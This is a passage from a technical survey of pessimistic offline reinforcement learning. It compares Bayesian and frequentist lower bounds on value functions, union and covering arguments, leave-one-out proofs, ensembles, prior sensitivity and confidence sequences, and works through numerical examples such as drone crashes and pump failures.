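To estimate w, the agent adds the observed reward to the value of the observed next state for each logged transition, then regresses these sums on the features. Jin and colleagues also give a Bayesian interpretation. With a standard normal prior on each entry of w and normal noise of variance 1, the posterior of w is normal with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹, where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all observations. Λ replaces the counts used in the tabular case. The posterior standard deviation of the one-step return is σ(s, a) = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is small where the log has many observations with similar features.

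As with the earlier credible ellipsoid, the squared error (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) has a chi-squared distribution, here with d degrees of freedom. With posterior probability 1 − δ it is at most χ²(d, 1−δ), so w lies in an ellipsoid around ŵ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, for every w in the ellipsoid and for every state and action,

φᵀw ≥ φᵀŵ − √χ²(d, 1−δ) · σ(s, a).

Whether w lies in the ellipsoid is a single event, so the failure probability doesn't have to be divided among the states. If w does lie in it, the one-step inequality holds in every state, even if there are uncountably many, and v̂ is a lower bound everywhere by the domination lemma. This ellipsoid is for one value function, unlike the earlier one, which covered every value function but only at one state.

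The Bayesian version relies on an approximation. The regression treats v as fixed in advance, but the agent computes v̂ from the same log. The stated probability is right only if the agent's posterior over the transitions makes the one-step returns jointly normal with this mean and covariance.

Suppose the return is w₁ + w₂x, where the state x runs from −1 to 1. The log has 100 observations spread evenly over this range, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the prior is negligible. The posterior standard deviation of the return is 0.1 in the middle and 0.2 at the ends. For d = 2 and δ = 5%, the ellipsoid's penalty is 2.45 standard deviations, or about 0.24 in the middle and 0.49 at the ends.

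The ellipsoid's penalty is still larger than necessary, because the ellipsoid also excludes lines that are too high. The exact penalty for a lower bound at every x is 2.14 standard deviations, which an agent could find by calibrating a band on posterior draws. This is about the same penalty as the union bound gives for three separate states, although it covers a continuum of states on a line.

The ellipsoid requires a larger penalty as the number of features grows. The last column below shows how many states the union bound could cover with the same penalty, using the same linear model and δ = 5%.

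| Features | Ellipsoid's penalty in standard deviations | States for the same union-bound penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 10²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 32.8 | 10²³⁴ |

With ten features and 1,000 states, the union bound is still the better choice, with a penalty of 3.9 standard deviations, provided the policy's action in each state is fixed. The ellipsoid is a poor choice for a table, which is a linear model with one feature for each state–action pair. For 1,000 pairs, it would raise the penalty from 3.9 to 32.8 standard deviations.

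A union bound is also needed if the transition probabilities change from step to step, because each of the H steps then needs its own ellipsoid and a share δ/H. For ten features and 100 steps, this raises the penalty from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations.

### A union bound over functions

The frequentist penalty that Jin and colleagues prove valid is β·σ(s, a), with

β = c·dH·√ln(2dHK/δ),

where K is the number of logged trajectories and c is an unspecified constant. The number of states doesn't appear. H does, because values can be as large as H. But β grows in proportion to d, while the radius of the ellipsoid grows only as about √d.

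The extra factor of √d comes from the familiar frequentist problem that v̂ depends on the data. The proof has to cover every value function that the algorithm might compute, and there are infinitely many. A covering argument reduces them to a finite number:

1. Choose a finite grid of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them in every state. The smallest possible size of such a grid is the covering number.
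2. Give each function on the grid an equal share of δ, and use the union bound to make the error bounds hold for all of them.
3. For any other function, use its nearest neighbour on the grid. The swap changes the expected next value by at most ε under the true probabilities and by at most ε under the estimated ones, so adding 2ε to the error bound is enough.

For the functions φᵀw with d = 10 features, where neither φ nor w is longer than 1, a grid with ε = 0.01 needs at most (1 + 2/ε)^d = 201¹⁰ functions, or about 10²³. Under Hoeffding's inequality, an error bound that holds for all of them at once is only 4.3 times as wide as the bound for one function. A grid ten times finer has about 10³³ functions and raises the factor to 5.1. The factor grows slowly because the width depends on the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, and for this class the logarithm is proportional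 to d.

The value functions of Jin and colleagues form a richer class because each has a penalty subtracted from it. The penalty contains the matrix Λ⁻¹, which has about d²/2 free entries, so the logarithm of the covering number grows as d² and its square root grows as d.

Jin and colleagues can avoid the covering argument by splitting the log into H groups of trajectories and using a different group at each step. The value function for the next step then doesn't depend on the data for the current one, and β falls from order dH to order √d·H, ignoring logarithms. But each regression has only K/H trajectories, which makes the standard deviations about √H times as large. Splitting therefore gives a tighter bound only if, roughly, there are more features than steps.

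### Caution everywhere or only at the start

Jin and colleagues require the penalty to be valid for all state–action pairs and steps simultaneously. They prove that the returned policy's value then falls short of the optimal policy's by at most twice the expected sum of penalties along the optimal policy's path. Large penalties where the optimal policy never goes therefore don't increase the bound. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of order β.

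Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are cautious only about the return from the start. In principle, their method works as follows:

1. For each policy, keep all the functions in the class that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the logged data.
2. Give the policy a score equal to the lowest start value among these functions.
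3. Return the policy with the highest score.

This is less pessimistic because a single function has to fit the data in all states. Suppose the straight line above gives the values of the states, and the agent starts at x = −1 or x = 1 with equal probability. Penalizing each state separately lowers the value by 0.49 at both ends, so the average start value also falls by 0.49. But no single line in the ellipsoid is that low at both ends. The average of a line's two end values is its value in the middle, which can be at most 0.24 below the estimate, so being pessimistic only about the average start value roughly halves the penalty.

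The function that is lowest at one starting state can be too high at other states. If the agent always starts at x = 1, the line in the ellipsoid that is lowest there is 0.49 below the estimate at x = 1 but 0.24 above it at x = −1. This line gives a valid lower bound at the starting state, but it isn't a pessimistic value function.

For linear functions with d features and a small, finite set of actions, Xie and colleagues prove an error of order √(d/n) with n samples, compared with √(d²/n) for the method of Jin and colleagues. If the constants and logarithms are similar, the same accuracy takes d times fewer samples, or 100 times fewer with 100 features. Xie and colleagues also make weaker assumptions. The function class has to contain a good approximation of each policy's value function and of its Bellman updates, but the transition probabilities need not be linear.

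The data splitting of Jin and colleagues also saves this factor. It gives the same dependence on d as caution at the start and keeps the guarantee for every state, but its bound is looser by a factor that depends on the number of steps.

Xie and colleagues still need a union bound, now over all pairs of a value function and a policy. An earlier version of their proof used greedy policies and contained a mistake in counting them. Correcting it would have made the bound depend on the number of actions, so they switched to softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its score.

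The method is also intractable, because it searches all policies for the highest score. Xie and colleagues therefore offer a practical version that alternates between two steps. It finds a function with a low start value and a small Bellman error for the current policy, then shifts the policy towards actions to which this function assigns high values. The proven error bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) for linear functions and n^(−1/5) in general, so halving it takes 8 or 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the intractable method.

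### Leaving out one state at a time

A tabular value function over S states has S free entries, so a grid that covers all value functions has S dimensions. Leave-one-out arguments need only a one-dimensional grid. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea for an agent that can request N samples of every state–action pair.

The difficulty is that the samples from a state s affect both the estimated transition probabilities at s and the value function v̂. To separate the two, the proof replaces s with a state that the agent can never leave and that pays a constant reward worth u in total. If u equals v̂(s), the values of all states stay the same.

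With the average probabilities, a worn water pump is worth 2.5 under "always run", the same as a machine that yields a reward of 0.25 a day forever. Replacing the worn pump with this machine leaves the value of a good pump at 6.25, even though the new problem uses no data on worn pumps. Those data therefore affect the value function only through the number 2.5.

The proof uses a grid of N + 1 values of u between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value when rewards are at most 1. For each u on the grid, the changed problem's value function is independent of the samples from s, so standard inequalities apply. A union bound covers all SA(N + 1) combinations of a state–action pair and a grid point. One of the grid's value functions is always within 1/(N(1 − γ)) of v̂, so the bound also holds for v̂ with a small correction.

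With 1,000 states, five actions, 100 samples per state-action pair, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the main term of the resulting error bound is only 1.28 times as large as for a value function chosen in advance. Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler argument, but it may give a sharp bound only if N grows as a power of S.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to a fixed log. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from every Bellman update, and the main part of this penalty is

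√( c_b · ln(N/((1 − γ)δ)) · Var / N(s, a) ).

Here N is the total number of logged transitions, N(s, a) is the number from that state–action pair, and Var is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated probabilities. The constant c_b sets the strength of the penalty. The number of states, S, doesn't appear in this penalty, whereas a standard penalty in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) contains the logarithm of HSA/δ.

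The number of states, S, can drop out of the union bound because a log of N transitions contains at most N different state–action pairs, and every unseen pair gets the maximum penalty, which is always large enough. This makes the penalty smaller only if there are fewer transitions than pairs. The main benefit of the leave-one-out argument is that the theorem holds with much less data. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of agents that explore, in which the optimal rate took effect only after about S³AH⁶ samples.

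Their own method needs a number of transitions of order

S·C / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

to come within ε of the optimal return, apart from logarithms, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. C measures how much less often the log visits the important state–action pairs than the optimal policy does. The required data still grow in proportion to S, as they do for any method that learns about each state separately. Leave-one-out arguments therefore help with large tables but not with continuous states. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) extends them to problems where the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

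The constants in these theorems are far too large for practical use. Li and colleagues prove their result for c_b of at least 144, and the corresponding constant in the sample size is about three million. With 100,000 transitions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the penalty is 49 standard errors of the estimated next value, while the Bayesian union bound over 1,000 states gives a penalty of 3.9 standard deviations.

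In their experiment, Li and colleagues set c_b to 0.05, which would reduce the penalty in this example to 0.9 standard errors. They tested the method on a gambler who bets on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time and tries to reach 50 dollars within 100 bets. With a sample size of 50, the cautious method beat ordinary value iteration from every starting balance. Its loss shrank almost exactly as 1/√N, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that a small penalty helps find better policies, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the computed values were too high.

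### Ensembles and tuned penalties

Deep offline methods also choose their penalties by performance. They represent the value function or the transition model with neural networks, for which covering arguments usually give bounds too loose to use. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same log from different random starting weights. Each update uses the lowest of their predictions, or the average minus a coefficient times their spread. Developers usually tune the coefficient and the number of networks by the return of the resulting policies, often measured in a simulator.

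A value function built from an ensemble's lowest predictions has no stated probability of satisfying the one-step inequality, either at one state or at all of them. Even if ten networks were independent draws from the correct posterior, the true one-step return would be below the lowest prediction with probability 1/11, or 9%. For 100 independent states, all the one-step inequalities would hold with probability 0.007%. Meeting the δ/S rule for those states with δ = 5% would take 1,999 networks. Real ensembles can do worse than independent draws, because networks with the same design and training data can make similar predictions where the log has no data.

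Xie and colleagues say that two well-known deep methods have sound arguments for tables but extend to function approximation only heuristically. They also note that tuning is especially hard offline, where even estimates of a policy's return can be unreliable. A simulator makes tuning easier, but the coefficient that gives the highest return may be far too small for a valid lower bound.

### Posteriors over action values

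Two papers from 2025 put a posterior directly on action values (the expected return from taking an action and then following a policy) and use it for exploration. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) gives each state–action pair a normal posterior with variance 64H³/(n + 1) after n visits. The agent draws a value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. Its regret over T steps is of order H²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is a factor of H above the lower bound for any algorithm.

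This posterior is too wide to give useful lower bounds. With H = 10, its standard deviation after 100 visits is 25, although no value can exceed 10. Agrawal and colleagues choose the variance to make the regret proof work, and they don't test whether the true values fall within the posterior's quantiles at the stated rates.

*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) builds a posterior from the Bellman equations that the optimal action values must satisfy. It samples from this posterior with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of candidate value functions towards the posterior in stages. When the data cover only some of the states, infinitely many value functions can satisfy the observed equations, and the posterior spreads over a large region. An agent with a fixed log would have the same problem, and its bounds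 for poorly covered states would depend mainly on the prior.

Guo and colleagues test their method on Deep Sea, a standard exploration problem, and list infinite state spaces among the open challenges. Each of their samples is a complete value function, so an agent could use the samples to calibrate a lower band for a finite set of states. But that band would bound the value of acting optimally, which can be higher than the value of any policy the agent can find from its log.

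## When can the stated probability be trusted?

A 95% guarantee computed from a posterior holds on average over models drawn from the prior. A model's failure rate is the probability that a log it generates leads to a bound that is too high in some state. Because the posterior guarantee holds for every log, the average failure rate over the prior is at most δ. A single model's failure rate can be as high as 100%, as it was for the pump that survives a worn day with probability 0.02. With δ = 5%, models with a failure rate of 50% or more can have up to 10% of the prior probability.

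Petrik and Russell drew the true model from the prior in their single-update test, so a violation rate near 5% confirms the calculation but can't show whether the prior was badly chosen.

Frequentist guarantees do carry over to every prior, on average over logs. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) starts from confidence sets that contain each fixed model with high probability. If the true model is drawn from a prior, the sets contain it with at least the same probability. This holds for any prior, including one that correlates the states.

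### Large samples and the far tail

Under the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution as observations accumulate. This distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and has the same spread as that estimate's sampling error. Posterior quantiles then become frequentist bounds at the same level, so the two readings of "95%" agree.

The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The true parameters must not lie at the edge of their range, the prior must give positive density to the region around them, and the data must be able to identify them. In a decision process, whether the data can identify the parameters depends on the log. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (2019) requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often, and all candidate models to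 allow the same transitions. If the policy that produced the log avoids some states, the log cannot meet the requirement on visits, however long it gets.

*Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning* (Milz, Shapiro and Zhou, 2026) proves a similar limit for the optimal value itself, in problems such as inventory control where the agent's decisions don't affect the unknown randomness. It also assumes that the optimal policy is unique. For data from a Markov chain, it assumes the normal approximation of the posterior, because the theorems it builds on cover only a single parameter.

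None of this says much about a quantile at level δ/S. The usual measure of convergence is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the distance is 1%, an event with normal probability 0.005% could have a posterior probability of 1%. For data with d + 1 possible outcomes, Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, bounds the distance by a constant times

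√( d² / (n θmin) ),

where n is the number of observations and θmin is the probability of the rarest outcome. With two outcomes, and ignoring the constant, getting this below 0.005% takes about 400 million expected observations of the rarer one. The true error is usually far smaller than such a bound, but the theorem can't vouch for the tail of a realistic log.

### Ninety-nine successes

For the ten-state chain, with 99 successes in 99 attempts in each state, the uniform prior gave a lower bound of 0.9484 on the advance probability q at α = 0.5%, the solution of q¹⁰⁰ = 0.005. The exact frequentist bound is 0.9479, the solution of q⁹⁹ = 0.005. Over the whole chain, the bound for the start state is 0.589 with the uniform prior and 0.586 with the frequentist method.

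This agreement comes from an identity, not from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which cannot explain it because the posterior is far from normal when no failure has occurred. With two outcomes and a uniform prior, the Bayesian bound after n attempts always equals the exact frequentist bound for n + 1 attempts, with the extra attempt counted as a success. If someone made that extra attempt, it would succeed with probability q, and the two bounds would then be equal. The exact bound is too high with probability at most α, so q times the Bayesian bound's failure rate is at most α, and the failure rate itself is at most α/q. At α = 0.5%, this limit is 0.53% when q is 0.948, but 25% when q is 0.02.

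Smaller changes to the prior matter more as α decreases. Another standard prior, due to Harold Jeffreys, uses half an imaginary observation of each outcome instead of one. With 99 attempts and values of q near the bound from a clean log, its highest failure rate is about 2.9 times the stated level at α = 5%, 3.9 times at 0.5% and 5.5 times at 0.005%. The union bound lowers α, which raises this ratio.

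### A prior with hundreds of safe flights in it

Suppose a drone can take off from any of ten depots. Each flight ends either in a crash or on one of 999 equally good landing pads. The reward is 1 for a safe flight and -100 for a crash. The log contains 99 flights from each depot. Dividing the permitted error of 5% equally among the depots allows 0.5% for each.

The uniform Dirichlet is a convenient prior, with one imaginary observation per outcome. Petrik and Russell use it in RiverSwim, which has far fewer states. Here it adds 999 imaginary safe landings and one imaginary crash. After 99 real flights without a crash, the 0.5% quantile corresponds to a crash probability of 0.48%, and the bound on the value of a flight is 0.51.

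If the true crash probability is 2%, a flight is worth −1.02. About one in seven logs from such a depot contains no crash, and the operator would then conclude that flying is profitable. The bound falls below the true value only if at least 11 of the 99 flights crash, so it is too high for more than 99.99% of logs, although the stated failure probability is 0.5%.

Listing 999 landing pads separately built into the prior an assumption that flying is safe, which the modeller did not intend. Grouping outcomes of equal value before choosing the prior removes this assumption, as the table shows for a log without crashes.

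| Assumption about crashes | Limit on crash probability | Bound on the value of a flight |
|---|---|---|
| One imaginary observation for each of 1,000 outcomes | 0.48% | 0.51 |
| At most 0.1% with prior probability 90%, otherwise anything | 3.2% | −2.2 |
| One imaginary safe flight and one crash | 5.2% | −4.2 |
| None (exact frequentist bound) | 5.2% | −4.3 |

The second row adapts a method that Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) use in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* to study underwater robots whose worst failures may never have occurred. They note that when an event has never been observed, the posterior is highly sensitive to the prior, and that experts can rarely justify a complete prior. They therefore ask experts only for the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few broad ranges, then compute the lowest and highest posterior mean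 over all priors that match those probabilities.

The same idea works for a quantile. In the drone example, the worst prior puts 90% of its weight on a crash probability of exactly 0.1%, where a clean log is the weakest evidence of safety, and the other 10% just above the limit being tested. The lowest limit that holds at the 0.5% level under this prior is 3.2%, so 3.2% holds at that level for every prior that matches the expert's statement.

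Data can also reveal a bad prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses sets of priors partly to detect prior–data conflict, meaning observations that would be surprising if the prior were right. Under the thousand-outcome prior, the probability of two or more crashes in 99 flights is 0.8%. If the true crash probability is 2%, 59% of logs contain two or more crashes, so a simple check would often detect the conflict. The check would not flag a log with no crashes, which is the most misleading log.

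### Borrowing from similar states

A hierarchical prior links the states through a common distribution, so evidence from other states replaces guesses about rare events. Behzadian and colleagues consider such models more practical than independent Dirichlet priors because they can generalise among states even when there are far fewer observations than states.

Suppose long experience shows that crash probabilities follow a Beta(2, 198) distribution across depots, with mean 1%. A new depot has had 20 flights and no crashes. At the 0.5% level, the upper limit on its crash probability would be 22% with a uniform prior for this depot alone, compared with 3.3% under the hierarchical model.

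This assumes that the new depot is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks it as different. If it stands beside a cliff and 10% of its flights crash, the limit is too low in almost every log of 20 flights. The shape of the common distribution also matters, especially in its tail, where there are few depots to learn from.

A modeller can allow for outliers by assuming that one depot in 20 is unlike the rest and could have any crash probability. This precaution seems worthwhile. With 20 clean flights, it raises the limit only from 3.3% to 3.5%, but after a single crash the limit is 11% instead of the original model's 4.2%. For the depot by the cliff, the failure rate drops from nearly 100% to 12%, which is the probability of seeing no crash there in 20 flights.

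### Errors outside the prior

More data usually correct a poor prior over a finite set of transition probabilities, but not a wrong state description. Suppose a mechanic listens to each worn pump and runs only the quiet ones, but the log records every pump as "worn". In 1,000 logged days of running, 10 pumps fail. An automatic controller that can't hear would run the noisy pumps too. If half of all worn pumps are noisy, and half of those fail within a day, the one-day survival probability under the controller is about 0.75, while the 2.5% posterior quantile computed from the log is 0.98. Milz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the posterior under a misspecified model concentrates on the candidates that best fit the data-generating process. A longer log from the same mechanic would only narrow the posterior around the wrong survival probability.

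Changing dynamics have a similar effect, because old observations keep their full weight. If an action succeeds in 950 of its first 1,000 attempts and its success probability then falls to 5%, the estimate takes about another 1,000 attempts to fall to one half. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, cap the weight of past data. With a cap of 100 observations, about 70 new attempts would be enough. However, the estimate then never becomes more precise than about 200 observations allow, even if nothing changes. When the researchers swapped the success probabilities of two actions in a 30-state chain, only their method, of those they tested, found the best policy both before and after the swap.

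Treating estimated rewards as known causes problems mainly after many observations, when the bound is tight. Suppose the final reward in the ten-state chain is estimated as 1 but is actually 0.95. After 99 successes per state, the bound at the start state is 0.589, which leaves ample room for this error. After 99,999 successes per state, the bound is 0.9995, which is certainly too high. In principle, this is easy to fix by drawing the reward and the transition probabilities from their joint posterior and taking the quantile of the resulting one-step return. This needs no additional share of δ because there is still one inequality per state. Estimating quantiles from too few posterior draws also adds error, even when the posterior is right.

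### Checks against fixed models

Suilen and colleagues tested interval-based learning on six problems with fixed true models, including a collision-avoidance task, a slippery grid and two betting games. They repeated each experiment 100 times and compared the worst-case performance predicted from the intervals with what the policy achieved in the true model. Predictions from point estimates were often too optimistic, while those from intervals were generally cautious, with some exceptions.

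Their preferred method updates an interval for each unknown transition probability rather than using posterior quantiles. The interval starts at nearly 0 to 1 and is treated as worth between 5 and 10 observations. If k of N attempts lead to a given next state, and the data don't conflict with the starting interval, the new interval runs from about k/(N + 10) to (k + 10)/(N + 10). Its width shrinks as 1/N, but sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. For a true probability of one half and 10,000 attempts, a single update produces an interval that contains the true value only about 7% of the time.

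The method therefore has no fixed coverage, although its predictions looked cautious on average. They could still have been too high in many individual runs, and the comparison covers only the return from the start.

They also test intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, with a total error probability of 1%. To apply the union bound, the printed formula mistakenly divides the half-width of the interval, instead of the error probability, by the number of transitions. With 180 transitions and 1,000 observations of each state–action pair, the correct half-width is 0.072, but the printed formula gives 0.0003. If the software follows the printed formula, the 99% guarantee doesn't apply to those runs.

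More recent evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems for reversible diffusions* (2025) fits a flexible Bayesian model to a continuous random process and counts how often 95% credible intervals contain the true value over 250 repetitions. For one quantity, the intervals contained the true value 66% of the time, rising to 90% when the observation period doubled. For another, the rate rose from 89% to 94%. These results support the theory's large-sample prediction, but they also show that coverage can be well below 95% with less data. Because the experiment used 95% intervals, it doesn't test quantiles as extreme as δ/S.

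### Bounds that stay valid as data arrive

An agent that keeps learning recomputes its bound many times. A Bayesian needs no correction for stopping when the latest bound looks good, but a frequentist has to split the error probability α among the reports, which loosens the bounds. If the i-th report is allotted 6α/(π²i²), with α = 0.5% and a report after every attempt, the exact lower bound on q after 99 successes falls from 0.948 to 0.860.

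A better option is a confidence sequence, a series of sets, one for each time step, that all contain the true parameter with joint probability at least 1 − α. The construction relies on martingales, quantities whose expected next value equals their current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For example, a gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 200.

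For a candidate value θ of the unknown parameter, let

R(θ) = prior density at θ / posterior density at θ.

R(θ) is the prior probability of θ divided by its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability under θ. If θ is the true value, each new observation multiplies R(θ) by a factor whose expected value is 1, so R(θ) is a martingale. The set of all θ with R(θ) < 1/α is therefore a confidence sequence. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves this for any prior that gives weight to every possible value, so the prior doesn't have to be right.

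For the chain with a uniform prior, the posterior density after 99 successes is 100q⁹⁹. The condition R < 200 becomes q⁹⁹ > 1/20,000, so the lower bound is 0.905. This is below 0.948 but above the 0.860 from splitting the error over reports. The operator may also keep the highest bound so far, because all the bounds hold simultaneously.

A prior that conflicts with the data makes the set wider but does not invalidate it. The drone's prior, with its 999 imaginary landings and one crash, made the posterior quantile fail. Applied here to the outcomes "crash" and "no crash", it gives a limit of 5.3% after 99 clean flights, instead of the posterior quantile's 0.48%. If 10 of the 99 flights had crashed, the limit would be 44%, compared with 26% from a uniform prior.

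Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, show the same contrast for an unknown function. They drew the function from one prior and analysed it with another. The ordinary posterior band was narrow and wrong after 3 observations, and still wrong after 60. The confidence sequence built from the same wrong prior was very wide at first and then narrowed around the function. They point out that with infinitely many parameters, data may never correct for a wrong prior.

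For transitions with several outcomes, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) derives the corresponding set from a Dirichlet prior. The set is convex and covers the whole vector of probabilities, so an agent can use it as an ambiguity set. If each state–action pair gets a share of δ, robust planning gives lower bounds that hold in all states, for all policies and at all times. In the chain, the bound at the start state is 0.9048¹⁰ = 0.368.

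The union bound over states isn't necessary for this. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) treats the method as a general way to turn a Bayesian model into a frequentist confidence set, including when earlier data influence what the agent observes next. When the method is applied to the complete chain, R is the product of the ten separate ratios, and a single event with probability δ covers everything. The bound for the start state rises to 0.609, slightly above the 0.586 from the exact bounds that hold at only one time. But the set couples the states, so the bound for the last state is also 0.609, compared with 0.905 from the separate sets.
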